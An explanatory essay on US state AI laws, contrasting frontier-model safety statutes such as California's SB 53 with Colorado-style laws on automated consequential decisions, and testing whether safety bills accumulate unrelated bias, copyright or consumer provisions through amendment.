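# Do catastrophic-risk AI bills pick up bias, copyright and consumer provisions?

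## Two families of state AI law and how a bill changes

In the United States, most law on artificial intelligence comes from the states. Congress has not passed a general AI statute, while lawmakers in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI-related bills in their 2026 sessions, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, by the startup advocacy group Engine. A few of those bills deal with catastrophic risk, the risk that a very powerful AI model will contribute to mass casualties or very large damage. Far more deal with ordinary and frequent harms, such as biased hiring software, chatbots that mislead children, or the use of copyrighted books as training data. Critics of the catastrophic-risk bills expect legislatures to add provisions on these ordinary harms to them. Testing that prediction requires knowing how the two main families of state AI law differ and when a legislature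 can change a bill.

### Laws on developers of frontier models

This family follows the pattern of California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. New York and Illinois have since enacted laws close to it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which defines a *frontier model* as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A supercomputer performing a billion billion operations a second would need a little over three years to reach this compute threshold.

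The threshold is a proxy for how dangerous a model is, which lawmakers cannot easily measure in advance. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that it is a poor one. They point out that no research shows that models above this particular threshold are especially likely to cause a catastrophe. And in 2024 OpenAI's small o1-mini model outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly fell outside the coverage of SB 1047, the earlier California bill that used the same threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather the law cover companies, for instance those that spend more than a set amount on AI research each year. SB 53 partly takes this approach. It keeps the compute threshold but reserves its heaviest duties for a *large frontier developer*, a company that together with its affiliates took in more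 than $500 million in the previous year.

The definition of *catastrophic risk* is just as restrictive. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or by escaping the control of its developer or user. A hiring program that turned away a million qualified people would not meet this test, because many small harms from separate decisions are not a single incident of the listed kinds.

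Building the model triggers the duties, even if nobody has been harmed. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, which explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. New York's version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, shortens the reporting period to 72 hours, gives oversight to an office in the Department of Financial Services and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois adds yearly independent audits, according to Edinger (2026) in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*.

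Halden, an invented company with revenue of $2 billion a year, starts training a model that will need 3 × 10^26 operations. Under California's law, it must now publish a safety framework and, before release, a report that summarizes its risk assessments. If a thief later copies the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that make the model work) and someone dies as a result, Halden must report that too. A rival with an equally large model but revenue of $50 million would have to publish a shorter release report and report the same kinds of incidents, but it would not need a framework or face the civil penalty.

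### Laws on decisions about people

The other family of laws covers *consequential decisions*, which are decisions about a person's access to things like a job, a lease, or a loan. Colorado's current statute, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), lists seven fields: education, employment, housing, lending and other financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services. Laws of this kind respond to concern about *algorithmic discrimination*, which occurs when an automated system causes unlawful differential treatment of protected groups or unlawful differential impact on them. An example would be a tenant-screening program that unlawfully marked down applicants of one ethnic group.

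Legislatures have tried both demanding and lighter versions of this kind of law. Colorado's 2024 act, the best-known demanding version, would have made companies run risk-management programs, write impact assessments and meet a duty of care. The lighter act that replaced it in 2026 mainly requires companies to tell people about the software and give them a way to contest the result.

The replacement covers *deployers*, the businesses that use a decision tool, and *developers*, those that make or sell it. It applies regardless of size and includes nonprofits, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*. A tool is covered if it "materially influences" a consequential decision, which means that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which start on the same day as Colorado's law, apply only to businesses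 above certain thresholds of revenue or data use, and only where software makes the decision without real human involvement.

Front Range Rentals, also invented, manages apartments in Denver with a dozen employees. It buys a program that scores applicants, and its staff rarely rent to anyone with a low score. Colorado's law requires the company to post a notice that it uses such a program. When the company turns an applicant down, it has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the program played. The applicant can then ask the company to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a person reconsider the decision. The program's maker has to give Front Range documentation on what the program is for and where it fails. The attorney general enforces these requirements under the state's consumer protection statute.

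MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, described the two families as rules for deployers and rules for the developers of the models themselves. This is roughly right, but Colorado also regulates developers, so the word "developer" in a bill does not show which family it belongs to. What triggers a bill's duties is a better guide. Front Range's program might be a simple statistical model that runs on a laptop, far below 10^26 operations, and the company would still have to give its applicants an explanation. Halden can sell a general chatbot in Colorado without becoming a developer of decision tools, provided it does not market the chatbot for consequential decisions and its terms of use forbid them. If Halden used its own model to rank job applicants in Colorado, it would take on a deployer's duties for that use, in addition to its duties as a frontier developer.

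### Copyright and consumer provisions

Some provisions fit neither family, and these are the other candidates for attachment to a safety bill.

Copyright usually enters AI bills through requirements to disclose training data. Since January 2026, California has required developers to post documentation about the training data of generative AI systems released since the start of 2022, according to CalMatters' bill digest. A federal court declined to block that law when a major developer challenged it. Another California bill, AB 412, would make developers keep databases of all copyrighted works in their training sets, a requirement Engine considers unworkable for startups.

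Chatbot rules typically require a company's bot to disclose that it is not human. Washington's HB 2225 does this for companion chatbots, which people use for company and conversation, and also requires a response to users who express thoughts of self-harm. Engine counted close to 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026, at least a dozen of which became law.

Pricing rules cover sellers that use personal data to estimate what each customer will pay. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan write in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* that most of the bills would require a clear notice, and some would ban the use of certain data. New York passed a notice requirement in 2025, and a retailers' federation challenged it as a violation of free speech.

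### Where a bill's text can change

A bill begins as the text its sponsor introduces, which is the baseline for judging whether a provision was added later. Any provision already in that text came from the bill's drafters, not from an amendment.

Most rewriting happens in committee, where a small group of legislators votes on amendments. The whole chamber can then amend the bill on the floor before it goes to the other chamber, which has its own committee and floor stages. If the second chamber changes anything, the first must agree to the changes, or "concur." Colorado's SB 26-189 went through this process in two weeks. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official page for the bill, lists its introduction in the Senate on May 1, three amendments in Senate committees on May 5 and 6, two on the Senate floor on May 6, and one in a House committee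 on May 8. The Senate concurred on May 12 by 34 votes to 1, and Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on May 14.

Bills can change substantially late in the process, and more than once. SB 53 had already passed the Senate when the Assembly took it up. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, committee amendments in July 2025 added yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, to check whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The Assembly revised the bill again on September 5. That version requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to a floor analysis from the California Legislature. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows that the Senate concurred eight days later, 29 to 8, and the enacted law does not require audits.

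Committee analyses can describe a bill with changes that have not yet been made. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed SB 1047 "as proposed to be amended," so someone who reads only their analysis could mistake an amendment for original text. It is safer to compare successive versions of the bill.

A *substitute* replaces a bill's whole text but keeps its number, so two versions of the same bill may share very little. New York's records use "substituted" differently. According to the log in BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the Assembly "substituted" S 8828 for A 9449, which means that the Senate's bill took the place of its twin in the Assembly. The change of number doesn't show whether the text changed.

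Once both chambers have passed identical text, clerks prepare the official copy for the governor, a step called *enrollment*. The governor can sign or veto a policy bill but cannot rewrite it, though the threat of a veto gives the governor a good deal of influence over the wording before the bill passes. In New York, the governor can also agree on changes with the legislature and sign the bill as it stands. The legislature then enacts the changes in a follow-up bill called a *chapter amendment*.

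New York's frontier safety law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, was changed this way. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reproduces the memorandum in which Governor Kathy Hochul set out the agreed changes and signed "on the basis of this agreement." The amendment that followed, S 8828, repealed the article that Hochul had signed in December 2025 and replaced it with a new one.

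### The main bills as of December 5, 2026

- California SB 1047 (frontier safety). Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.
- California SB 53 (frontier safety). Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.
- New York RAISE Act (frontier safety). Hochul signed the original on December 19, 2025 and the chapter amendment on March 27, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.
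- Illinois SB 315 (frontier safety). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, as reported in WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The mandatory audits begin in 2028.
- Utah HB 286, Tennessee HB 1898 and Nebraska LB 1083 (frontier safety together with child protection). Legislators introduced all three for the 2026 sessions. None of these states is among the three with enacted frontier laws in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report of October 22.
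- Michigan HB 4668 and Massachusetts S. 2630 (frontier safety). Both were still at an early stage in mid-2026, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, another think-tank study.
- Connecticut SB 5 (frontier developers, chatbots and youth safety in one bill). The state adopted it in 2026.
- Colorado SB 24-205 (consequential decisions). The state enacted it in 2024, postponed it, and repealed it on May 14, 2026, before it had taken effect.
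- Colorado SB 26-189 (consequential decisions). Polis signed this replacement the same day, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI might delay it, but Zweifel-Keegan still gave the January date on November 20. The attorney general's rules were in draft when Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for another year to comply.
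- New York S 1169 (algorithmic discrimination). The Senate passed it and sent it to the Assembly in June 2026.

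## The argument that safety bills attract unrelated provisions

Few critics of frontier safety bills make the whole case that such a bill will fill up with other causes. Most argue for one part of it. Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. A bill that looks likely to pass is a vehicle that people with stalled proposals want to use.
2. The bill's sponsors need votes, and they accept other people's provisions to get them.
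3. The rules of state legislatures do not stop them.
4. A regulator, once a law creates it, looks for more to regulate.

The first three premises would lead to *accretion*, in which amendments add provisions on harms the sponsor didn't write the bill to address. The fourth concerns the years after enactment and could hold even if a bill's text never changed.

### Who makes the argument

Critics of SB 1047 worried most about the regulator. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later co-wrote the case for regulating companies instead of models, developed this worry in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. People debating the bill online attributed the same warning to the economist Tyler Cowen, but Ball wrote the critique that appeared on Cowen's blog, *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024). In it, he objected mainly to the bill's basic mechanism, which made developers guarantee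 under penalty of perjury that their models had no hazardous capability.

Others feared that officials would widen the law themselves. *Block SB 1047*, published in From the New World, a newsletter hostile to AI safety regulation, warned that unelected officials could change the standards at will. *California's Push to Regulate AI Goes Too Far*, from the think tank FAI, pointed to a clause that covered models with "similar" performance to those above the compute threshold. Regulators would have decided what "similar" meant.

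Companies made a looser version of this argument against SB 53. *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that they opposed even this more modest bill as the first step down a slippery slope. OpenAI warned lawmakers that they could be creating the "CEQA of AI innovation," referring to the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970. That law looked like a simple requirement to avoid environmental damage, but people came to use it to delay construction through lawsuits. The comparison is about how litigants use a law after it passes, so it gives more support to the fear that a law's reach will grow than to the fear that a bill will attract amendments.

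Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published the day after Newsom vetoed the bill, comes closest to predicting that safety bills will gain other subjects. In it, Ball quoted the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had asked whether safety advocates should now join a "popular front" for an omnibus AI bill that combined SB 1047 with rules for unions, actors, disinformation and AI ethics. Ball hoped they would not. But Wiblin was describing a strategy that safety advocates might choose, not other people adding provisions to a narrow bill. None of these pieces predicts that a legislator will attach a copyright or discrimination rule to a safety bill.

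### A bill that will pass as a vehicle

The first premise draws on the old idea of a *rider*. *The Single-Subject Rule* (Briffault 2019) defines a rider as a provision that could not pass on its own and that someone attaches to a bill considered likely to pass.

A California bill against AI discrimination by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan failed to pass on its own in 2024, in the same session in which SB 1047 reached the governor, according to KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*. But any provision added to SB 1047 would have failed too, because Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. He signed 17 other AI bills from that session by his own count, which Ball cites in Hyperdimensional. A legislator whose AI proposal had some support could therefore get it enacted without attaching it to the most contested AI bill in the state.

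The argument that safety bills attract unrelated provisions has a weakness when applied to AI. Riders make most sense when few bills advance, as is often the case in Congress. In a state legislature that passes many AI bills a year, legislators can attach a provision to other bills, and the publicity around a safety bill makes it harder to add one quietly.

SB 53 gives a better test because Bauer-Kahan had both a motive to add a discrimination rule and the opportunity to press for one. She chaired the Assembly committee that amended the bill in July 2025, as the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) shows. The committee's amendments instead included audits and a revenue threshold for covered companies.

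### Trading provisions for votes

Political scientists call the second process *logrolling*, or vote trading. It differs from a rider because neither proposal has a majority by itself. Suppose a three-member legislature is considering a safety bill and a discrimination bill, and each number is how much a member gains or loses if a bill passes.

| | Member A | Member B | Member C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
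| Safety bill alone | +5 | −1 | −1 | +3 |
| Discrimination bill alone | −1 | +5 | −1 | +3 |
| Both in one bill | +4 | +4 | −2 | +6 |

Each bill alone fails by two votes to one. Combined, they pass by two to one, and the legislature as a whole is better off because A and B each care a great deal about one subject and only slightly about the other. If every −1 becomes −3, A and B still gain 2 each from the combined bill, so it still passes, but C loses 6 and the total is −2.

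The research Briffault reviews supports both halves of this example. Courts and reformers long treated logrolling as an abuse, and the usual case cited is the Smoot-Hawley Tariff of 1930, which protected many industries at the country's expense. Modern scholars are more forgiving because trading lets members act on how strongly they feel and gives small parties and minorities some chance of passing what matters most to them. Trading doesn't guarantee a good result, but there is no reason to assume that a majority built by trading does more harm than any other. The important finding for the accretion argument is that trading is normal. In Kansas, for example, a trial court found that legislators had added the removal of teachers' job protections to a school funding law to win votes from people who wanted the funding.

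Sponsors of safety bills would probably accept unrelated provisions in exchange for votes if they were short of them. SB 1047 passed the Assembly 49 to 15 and the Senate 29 to 9, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post based on anonymous accounts from supporters. A majority is 41 in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate. These margins suggest that the sponsors had little need to add a new subject to win the last few votes. They are not conclusive, because any bargaining would have come before the final votes and could have widened the margins.

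They lacked the governor's signature. In the July 2025 hearing on SB 53, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, told the committee that the administration had to be on board this time, given the veto. Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, who had not voted for SB 1047, urged him to spend the next two months settling his differences with the opposition. The opposition consisted largely of business groups that wanted narrower definitions and fewer disclosures. Bargaining with them follows the same logic as vote trading, except that the sponsor gains support by removing provisions rather than adding them.

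The premise has some support when it comes to allies outside the legislature. Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit, wanted a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for academics and others who could not afford their own computing power. The group became one of SB 1047's three co-sponsoring organizations. Astral Codex Ten reports that "apparently someone made some kind of deal" and the two wish lists went into one bill. That is hearsay from one side, but it plausibly explains how CalCompute and catastrophic risk ended up together. A deal like this, made while sponsors are still drafting, is *bundling*. Comparing later versions of the bill will not reveal it, because the first version already contains both subjects.

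The actors' union SAG-AFTRA's support for SB 1047 is evidence against this argument. Judging by its letter to the governor, the union was mainly concerned about AI that copies actors' voices and takes their jobs, yet it backed the bill, which had no clause on voices. It also supported two separate bills on digital replicas of performers and the likenesses of dead people, which KQED lists among those awaiting Newsom's decision. Ball saw the union's support for SB 1047 as a sign that AI safety might become a general movement against AI. That may be right, but a bill can gain a broader coalition without gaining provisions on other subjects.

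### What state constitutions allow in one bill

Congress can combine almost anything in one statute, but Briffault counts 43 state constitutions with some form of *single-subject rule*, which limits each bill to one subject and usually requires the title to state it. Legislatures adopted these rules, mostly from the 1840s on, to prevent riders and logrolling. If courts enforced them strictly, the third premise would fail in most of the states with frontier safety bills.

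Nobody has a good definition of a subject. A Pennsylvania court remarked in 1895 that any two subjects can be treated as one if viewed from far enough back, and a Michigan court observed a century later that almost any statute could be split into several. A bill on bioweapons and biased hiring software can accurately be described as covering two harms or as covering artificial intelligence, and the constitutions do not specify how general a subject may be.

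Under California's constitution, a statute "shall embrace but one subject," which its title must express. According to Capitol Weekly's *California legislation and the single subject rule*, the leading case is *Harbor v. Deukmejian* (1987), under which a statute is valid if its provisions are functionally related, or if they are "reasonably germane" to one another or to the law's purpose. In a bill about AI, a provision on discrimination by AI systems would have a fair chance of meeting this test.

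Illinois courts have struck down laws for covering more than one subject, though they start by giving the legislature the benefit of the doubt. In *Wirtz v. Quinn* (2011), the Illinois Supreme Court required a "natural and logical connection" between each provision and the single subject. It upheld a law that legalized video gambling, raised the tax on candy and changed the weight limits for trucks, because each part raised money for construction projects or helped to carry out a part that did. The opinion also describes two laws the court had struck down. The one in *Johnson v. Edgar* (1997) had grown from an 8-page bill to 200 pages that covered child sex offenders, eavesdropping by employers and a fee on fuel. The state defended it as a law on "public safety," which the court rejected as too vague a subject. The other law combined criminal justice with hospital liens.

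The constitutions of Utah, Colorado and Tennessee have the usual rule that a bill may have only one subject, which its title must express. Utah's supreme court has said that the state constitution does not limit how broad that subject may be, and has admitted that the line between forbidden logrolling and "horse-trading" may be fine. In a 2006 Colorado case on a ballot measure, a dissenting justice complained that the court applied the single-subject requirement without any uniformity.

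New York's rule covers only private and local bills, so it does not apply to a statewide law such as the RAISE Act. Only one other state limits its rule this way.

Courts in most states defer to the legislature when they apply the single-subject rule. By 1990 Maryland's courts had found only two violations in 139 years, and by 2005 Minnesota's had found five in 148, according to cases that Briffault cites. Judges in various states have accepted "education," "transportation" and "utilities" as single subjects. "Artificial intelligence" is no broader than these, so a legislature could probably combine catastrophic risk with discrimination, copyright or chatbots in one bill. A provision on hospital liens would be harder to defend in an AI bill. The rule is therefore a reasonable barrier to provisions unrelated to AI, but it offers little protection against the ones that critics of safety bills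 have in mind.

Illinois shows that rules on timing can do little to slow late additions to a bill. Its constitution requires each chamber to read a bill by title on three different days. It also has the leaders of both chambers certify that the legislature followed the procedure, and the courts accept the certificate without checking, under the *enrolled-bill doctrine*. A column in the Daily Chronicle (2023) quotes an appellate court that said the doctrine "belittles the language of the oaths" that officials take, but it remains in force. Miller (2025), in *Two more Republican-filed Enrolled Bill Doctrine lawsuits fail*, reported that a county judge had thrown out a Republican challenge under the three-readings rule and that the plaintiffs planned to appeal.

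The third premise is therefore mostly right for the kinds of provision at issue, but it establishes only that legislators can add them. Whether they want to depends on the first two premises, which have weaker evidence.

### A regulator in search of work

Ball's argument about regulators is the most developed part of the case. In Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, he imagines working at the Frontier Model Division, an agency that SB 1047, as then drafted, would have created. The division exists to prevent catastrophes, but none occur for years. The staff's official job is to receive and file safety certifications, and they want to show that they are useful.

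In Ball's scenario, parents then start using AI to teach their children at home, and public schools lose pupils. Teachers' unions and legislators ask the division, the one agency that knows about the models, whether they are biased and whether they follow the state curriculum. The division has no authority over these questions, but legislators control its budget. So it reviews the certifications again and finds that a developer has not given "reasonable assurance" that its model is safe. It asks for internal records, or there is a lawsuit. In the next session, grateful legislators give the division more staff and wider powers. Ball adds that the division could have changed the compute threshold for fine-tuned models as it liked, perhaps even industry by industry.

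In Ball's scenario, bias is a pretext for using the safety law, which no one has amended. In Hyperdimensional's *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, he defends the general assumption by saying that executive agencies have spent two decades stretching existing law to its breaking point. His scenario needs an agency that began with one harm to end up policing an unrelated one, but he gives no example of that there.

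The argument is much more plausible as a prediction of voluntary guidance than of legal liability, as a 2024 online exchange about SB 1047 shows. An opponent of the bill imagined Newsom using it to shut down Elon Musk's chatbot Grok over political misinformation. A defender replied that the bill covered only "critical harms" such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The opponent pointed to a catch-all phrase about other grave harms to public safety, then predicted more modestly that the new board would issue guidance on "best practices" that included misinformation. As the defender said, guidance that nobody has to follow is much weaker than legal liability, but a company that depends on a regulator's goodwill may follow it anyway. Newsom vetoed the bill, so neither of them could be proved right.

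Ball's scenario depends entirely on an agency with a single job, a vague standard, and the power to redefine which models the law covers, all of which a legislature can change. Amendments in August 2024 removed the Frontier Model Division from SB 1047. From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* responded that the sponsors had eliminated it "in name only," because a Board of Frontier Models remained. Under SB 53, companies report safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which also handles fires and earthquakes.

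Wiener's experience is also fair evidence that not every agency wants more power. In a podcast interview, *Scaling Laws*, by Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener (2025), he called choosing an agency to administer a law one of the most annoying parts of legislating, and said the agencies that make sense for the job say they don't want it. This doesn't refute Ball, because the agency he describes has no other work and would disappear if it had nothing to do. Together, the two accounts suggest that giving the task to a busy existing office is a way to limit the growth Ball fears.

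A reader of Ball's essay raised a different objection. Without a regulator, the reader argued, politicians would respond to a scandal, such as someone making a model produce racist material, by writing a new law in a panic. That law would be broader and worse than a minimal one passed earlier. The reply in Hyperdimensional accepted the concern but argued that there were much cheaper ways to address it than a permanent agency.

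### Narrow bills as what the critics wanted

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, defended bills aimed at AI disasters in June 2025, while the RAISE Act was awaiting Hochul's decision. *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (Salib, 2025) responds to Ball and two other legal writers who agreed that AI might cause disasters but opposed these bills. Salib is himself skeptical of AI regulation and thinks the average AI bill is "horrible," but he argued that SB 1047 and RAISE were better than average by the critics' own criteria. They covered only companies that spent over $100 million on training, did not let private parties sue, and let companies choose their own safety measures. He argued that if such bills fail, the likely alternatives are worse laws or none.

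Salib was answering complaints about vague terms, thinly staffed agencies and conflicting state laws, and he does not discuss riders. Applied to riders, his reply would be that rejecting a narrow bill because it might become broad leaves only bills that are already broad. That reasoning works only if narrow bills usually stay narrow, which Salib assumes. In the one change to SB 1047 that he describes, the sponsors did narrow the bill, by excluding cases where a model merely supplied information available elsewhere. He also thought that other states might copy a well-drafted law instead of writing incompatible ones, and New York and Illinois did largely follow California.

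Wiener said SB 53 was meant to address catastrophic risks, not every harm from AI. "The risks that we're focused on in SB53 are more catastrophic risks," he told Bauer-Kahan's committee in July 2025, according to CalMatters' transcript, and he listed weapons, major cybercrime and threats to critical infrastructure. He reminded the committee that it had dealt with deepfakes and algorithmic discrimination in other bills. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, he acknowledged that his constituents also worried about discrimination, lost jobs and chatbots that encourage suicide.

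The next committee does not have to follow an author's stated purpose for a bill, but in California the author's cooperation matters a lot, and Wiener had said publicly what this bill was for. A colleague who wanted to add a discrimination rule would have had to explain why it did not belong in one of the other bills Wiener had just mentioned.

### What successive versions should show

If people with stalled proposals attach them to safety bills, the introduced text will cover only catastrophic risk, and a provision on another harm will appear later, probably once the bill has cleared one chamber and looks likely to pass. The provision's wording may match that of a bill that failed in the same session. Such a match would be the best evidence of a rider, because it would show where the provision came from.

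If sponsors trade provisions for votes, there should also be evidence outside the bill's text. Soon after a new provision appears, a legislator who had opposed the bill would vote for it, or an organization would move from "oppose" to "support" in the committee's list. Additions should also be more common when the vote is close. When a sponsor has to satisfy a governor or a company, the same bargaining should remove provisions and raise thresholds.

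If the constitutional rules restrain legislators, New York's bills should contain more unrelated provisions than those of California, Illinois or Utah. If courts are as lenient as they appear, the states' bills should differ little, except that the additions will nearly all have something to do with AI.

Ball's premise is the hardest to check by comparing versions of a bill, because most of what he predicts happens after the governor signs it. The text can show only whether officials would have room to expand the law's scope, through a power to redefine covered models, a catch-all category of harm, or a new agency with no other duties. Amendments adding these provisions would support his premise even if the bill never mentions bias or copyright, while removing them would be evidence against it.

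## How to tell an unrelated provision from a supporting one

Comparing a bill's versions shows what legislators added, but someone still has to judge whether each addition is unrelated to the bill's purpose. A bill on catastrophic risk could late in the process gain both protection for employees who report dangers and a ban on biased hiring software, but only the ban would support the critics' prediction.

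Accretion occurs when an amendment adds a provision on a harm that the introduced bill did not address. It is easy to confuse with several other changes. A bill might require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks for catastrophic risk, with a $1 million penalty for violations.

- A committee adds a ban on biased hiring software. This is accretion.
- The sponsor writes the same ban into the bill before introducing it. This is bundling.
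- A committee protects engineers who report that their employer is ignoring its framework. This is a *supporting provision*, since it helps the state find out about catastrophic risks.
- A committee exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, or takes out a hiring ban that was already there. Either change is *narrowing*.
- A committee cuts the penalty to $100,000. This is *weakening*. The bill still covers the same subject and the same companies.
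- A committee adds the hiring ban, and a later amendment deletes the safety frameworks. This is *displacement*. The bill keeps its number but no longer deals with catastrophic risk.

### Three tests for a provision

The single-subject tests that courts use are too loose to detect accretion, because they would allow most of the provisions that critics of safety bills worry about. Gilbert's *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process* proposes a test based on votes. A judge would divide a law into functionally related parts and ask whether each would win a majority on its own, assuming that legislators kept their promises to one another. A part that would lose is a rider. In Gilbert's account, a rider leaves most legislators worse off, because someone with control over procedure attached it without offering its opponents anything. A vote trade leaves most of them better off. This distinction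 is useful, but it concerns how a provision got its votes, so a discrimination rule that a sponsor accepted in exchange for support would pass Gilbert's test even though it is accretion.

Three questions about what a provision does are more useful:

1. Harm: does it reduce the harm that the introduced bill set out to address?
2. Companies: does it bind the companies that have the bill's main duties?
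3. Trigger: does the same fact bring it into force?

Ball and Ramakrishnan distinguish laws triggered by a property of the model, by how someone uses it, or by the company that builds it. SB 1047 is their example of a law triggered by the model, and Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill, is their example of one triggered by use. A duty that applies when an employer screens job applicants is triggered by use, so it would be out of place in a bill like SB 1047.

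The harm question decides whether an addition is accretion, and the other two show how far it extends the law's reach. Suppose a committee had added "unlawful discrimination" to SB 1047's list of critical harms. The same developers would have had the same duties for the same models, so the answers to the company and trigger questions would not have changed. But Halden, the invented developer from earlier, would have had to cover bias as well as bioweapons in its safety protocol, so the addition would have been accretion even though it created no new section.

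The harm test has the same weakness as the courts' single-subject rule, since its result depends on how broadly one describes the harm. Briffault warned in CSG Midwest's *Capital Closeup* (2024) that this kind of discretion can lead judges to "outcome-driven decisions." The safest course is to use the introduced bill's definition of the harm, even if an amendment later widens it.

### Where the tests disagree

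SB 1047's duties for cloud providers show why the company test cannot determine whether a provision is unrelated or supporting. The April 8 text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required operators of large computing clusters to collect the identity, payment details and contact information of any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model. It also required operators to keep records for seven years and be able to shut the cluster down in an emergency.

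These customer checks fail the company test, since a cloud provider may never train a frontier model itself, but they pass the harm test. In the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), Senator Wiener explained that they would help prevent misuse by "malicious actors and geopolitical adversaries." The trigger was also nearly the same as for developers. The bill covered clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, and a cluster running at that speed would reach the developer trigger of 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days.

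The other duty was to publish a uniform price schedule, and it applied to both cluster operators and developers that sold access to covered models. The developers' half of this rule passes the company test, because developers were already the bill's main target. But it fails the harm test, because the rule was meant to help startups compete and would have done little to prevent a catastrophe. Economic Security California Action, a co-sponsor of the bill, told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to cloud computing and large models and could favor some customers over others.

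Someone who used only the company test would misclassify both provisions, treating the customer checks as unrelated and the developers' half of the price rule as supporting.

| Provision | Same harm? | Same companies? | Same trigger? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Yes | No | Nearly | Supporting |
| Uniform price schedule | No | Partly | Partly | Consumer and competition |
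| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Supporting |
| CalCompute | Partly | No | No | Separate subject |
| Child-protection plan | No | Often | Sometimes | Child safety |

Whistleblower protection is usually the easiest of these to classify. As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects certain employees who report a serious danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. The anonymous internal reporting channel in SB 1047's final version also covered violations of "any other law." An employee could have used it to report discrimination, but the bill created no new rule on discrimination.

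CalCompute is harder to classify because one of its purposes in SB 1047 was research on the safe deployment of large models, alongside wider access to computing power. But it gave work to a state agency instead of a company, and it depended on funding from the legislature. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, opposed SB 1047 but praised the inclusion of CalCompute, which suggests that it was separable from the safety duties. It is best described as a second subject that the sponsors bundled into the bill, though not one that concerns bias, copyright, consumers or children.

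A child-protection plan explains how a company will protect minors who use its chatbot. Several 2026 bills paired such plans with safety frameworks, sometimes for the same developers, but harm to individual children is a different problem from a mass-casualty incident.

### Weakening does not rule out accretion

A safety bill can lose penalties and gain subjects at the same time, so its supporters would not settle the critics' objection by pointing out that its sponsors spent months making concessions. A committee might cut the penalty in the invented bill by 90 percent to satisfy AI companies and add a chatbot rule in the same set of amendments to satisfy parents' groups. Anyone who recorded only that the bill had become weaker would miss the added subject.

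The reverse mistake is to treat every new duty as a new subject. According to the California Assembly's *SB 1047*, a staff analysis from 2024, amendments proposed in committee would have removed an exemption from the bill's duties and required outside audits from 2028. Both changes would have made the bill stricter, but both concerned catastrophic risk. SB 53 also kept the same subject as its duties changed. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that legislators removed its audit requirement and later added a duty for developers to send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models.

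Ordinary language makes this harder to follow. The staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor," SB 1047, and described its approach as light-touch and based on transparency. But both bills addressed catastrophic risk. Most of the difference the staff described was in how much each bill demanded of developers, so "weaker" would have been more exact.

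### How keyword searches mislead

Searching each version of the two California bills for words such as "discrimination," "training data" and "consumer" mostly turns up passages that are not bias, copyright or consumer provisions.

The price schedule provision in SB 1047's April text barred developers from "unlawful discrimination or noncompetitive activity in determining price or access." Committee staff listed "anti-discrimination provisions" among the bill's main elements. Read literally, the rule might also have covered a developer that refused to sell to customers because of their race, but it did not address how software treats job applicants or tenants.

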